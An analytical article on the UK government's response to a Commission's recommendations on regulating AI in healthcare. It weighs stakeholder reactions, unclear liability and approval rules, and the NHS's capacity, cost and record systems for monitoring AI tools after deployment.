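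Many of the bodies that welcomed the plan had helped to shape it, so their approval is weak evidence that it will work. The Health Research Authority, for instance, had worked closely with the Commission while it wrote its recommendations. The conditions these bodies attach are more informative. In the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), its chief executive, Matt Westmore, says the benefits of AI will depend on keeping the confidence of patients and the public. He also wants the rules for research and for regulation to stay connected as tools move into wider use. This matters most for staged authorisation, where it is unclear whether supervised use counts as research.

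The commitment to patient engagement may partly meet HSSIB's wish for easy ways to raise concerns. But the government's acceptance of all 44 recommendations does not address Medical Protection's complaint about product liability law, because the complaint is about something the Commission left out.

Suppliers were enthusiastic too. Ciaron Hoye of the software company OneAdvanced told Healthcare Management that continuous monitoring and human oversight become particularly important as AI spreads through clinical work. According to another response in the same article, the Commission was calling for a standard under which clinicians sign off every note, but HTN's summary of the recommendations contains no such general rule. If companies and hospitals read the recommendations differently, the MHRA will have to specify in its guidance which uses need a person's approval.

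### Whether the NHS can do the work

The most important condition, which Dixon set in September, is that the NHS must have the capacity, skills and systems for the job. ai@cam similarly argued that policy must now build institutions able to adopt, monitor and learn from AI.

By a rough calculation, testing and reviewing AI tools could take a hospital trust slightly more than one full-time job. Suppose the trust uses 20 tools, and each tool's maker updates it once a month. If testing an update on the trust's own equipment takes half a day, testing takes 120 working days a year. Reviewing each tool's results every month, also at half a day each, takes another 120.

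One such post at £60,000 a year in each of 200 trusts would cost £12 million a year. That is ten times the Airlock's annual funding but very little for the NHS, so money for analysts is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Trusts may find it harder to recruit people who understand both statistics and clinical work, since technology companies want them too. The £12 million also excludes the time of doctors, which is scarcer and would be needed to investigate when a tool's results changed.

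Sharing the testing of updates would reduce the total work. If 100 trusts each spent half a day testing the same update, they would use 50 working days. A national team might do the common tests in five days and leave each trust an hour of checks on its own scanners, or about 18 days in all. GP practices would gain even more, because few could employ an analyst. But a national team could not replace local checks entirely.

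Staff's skills in using AI depend partly on the professions. The Royal College of Radiologists offers to support doctors' training in AI in *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. This should help radiologists to judge when a tool is wrong, but training would take time away from the backlog of unread scans, and hospitals would have to plan for that.

The record systems may take longest to put in place. A cancer missed on an X-ray at one hospital may be found later at another, so the two would have to link their records. The Airlock can help to work out which results are worth tracking, but it won't link the records of hospitals that store them in different ways. Manufacturers' performance reports can't supply the missing information either, because manufacturers know what their software concluded but not what happened to the patient.

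If the MHRA requires regular monitoring before hospitals can do it, some hospitals will probably submit unchecked reports, and others will avoid useful tools. It would be safer to let hospitals adopt the higher-risk tools only once they show they can track the results, with extra help for those furthest behind. That would slow adoption in places, which most people in the surveys seemed willing to accept.
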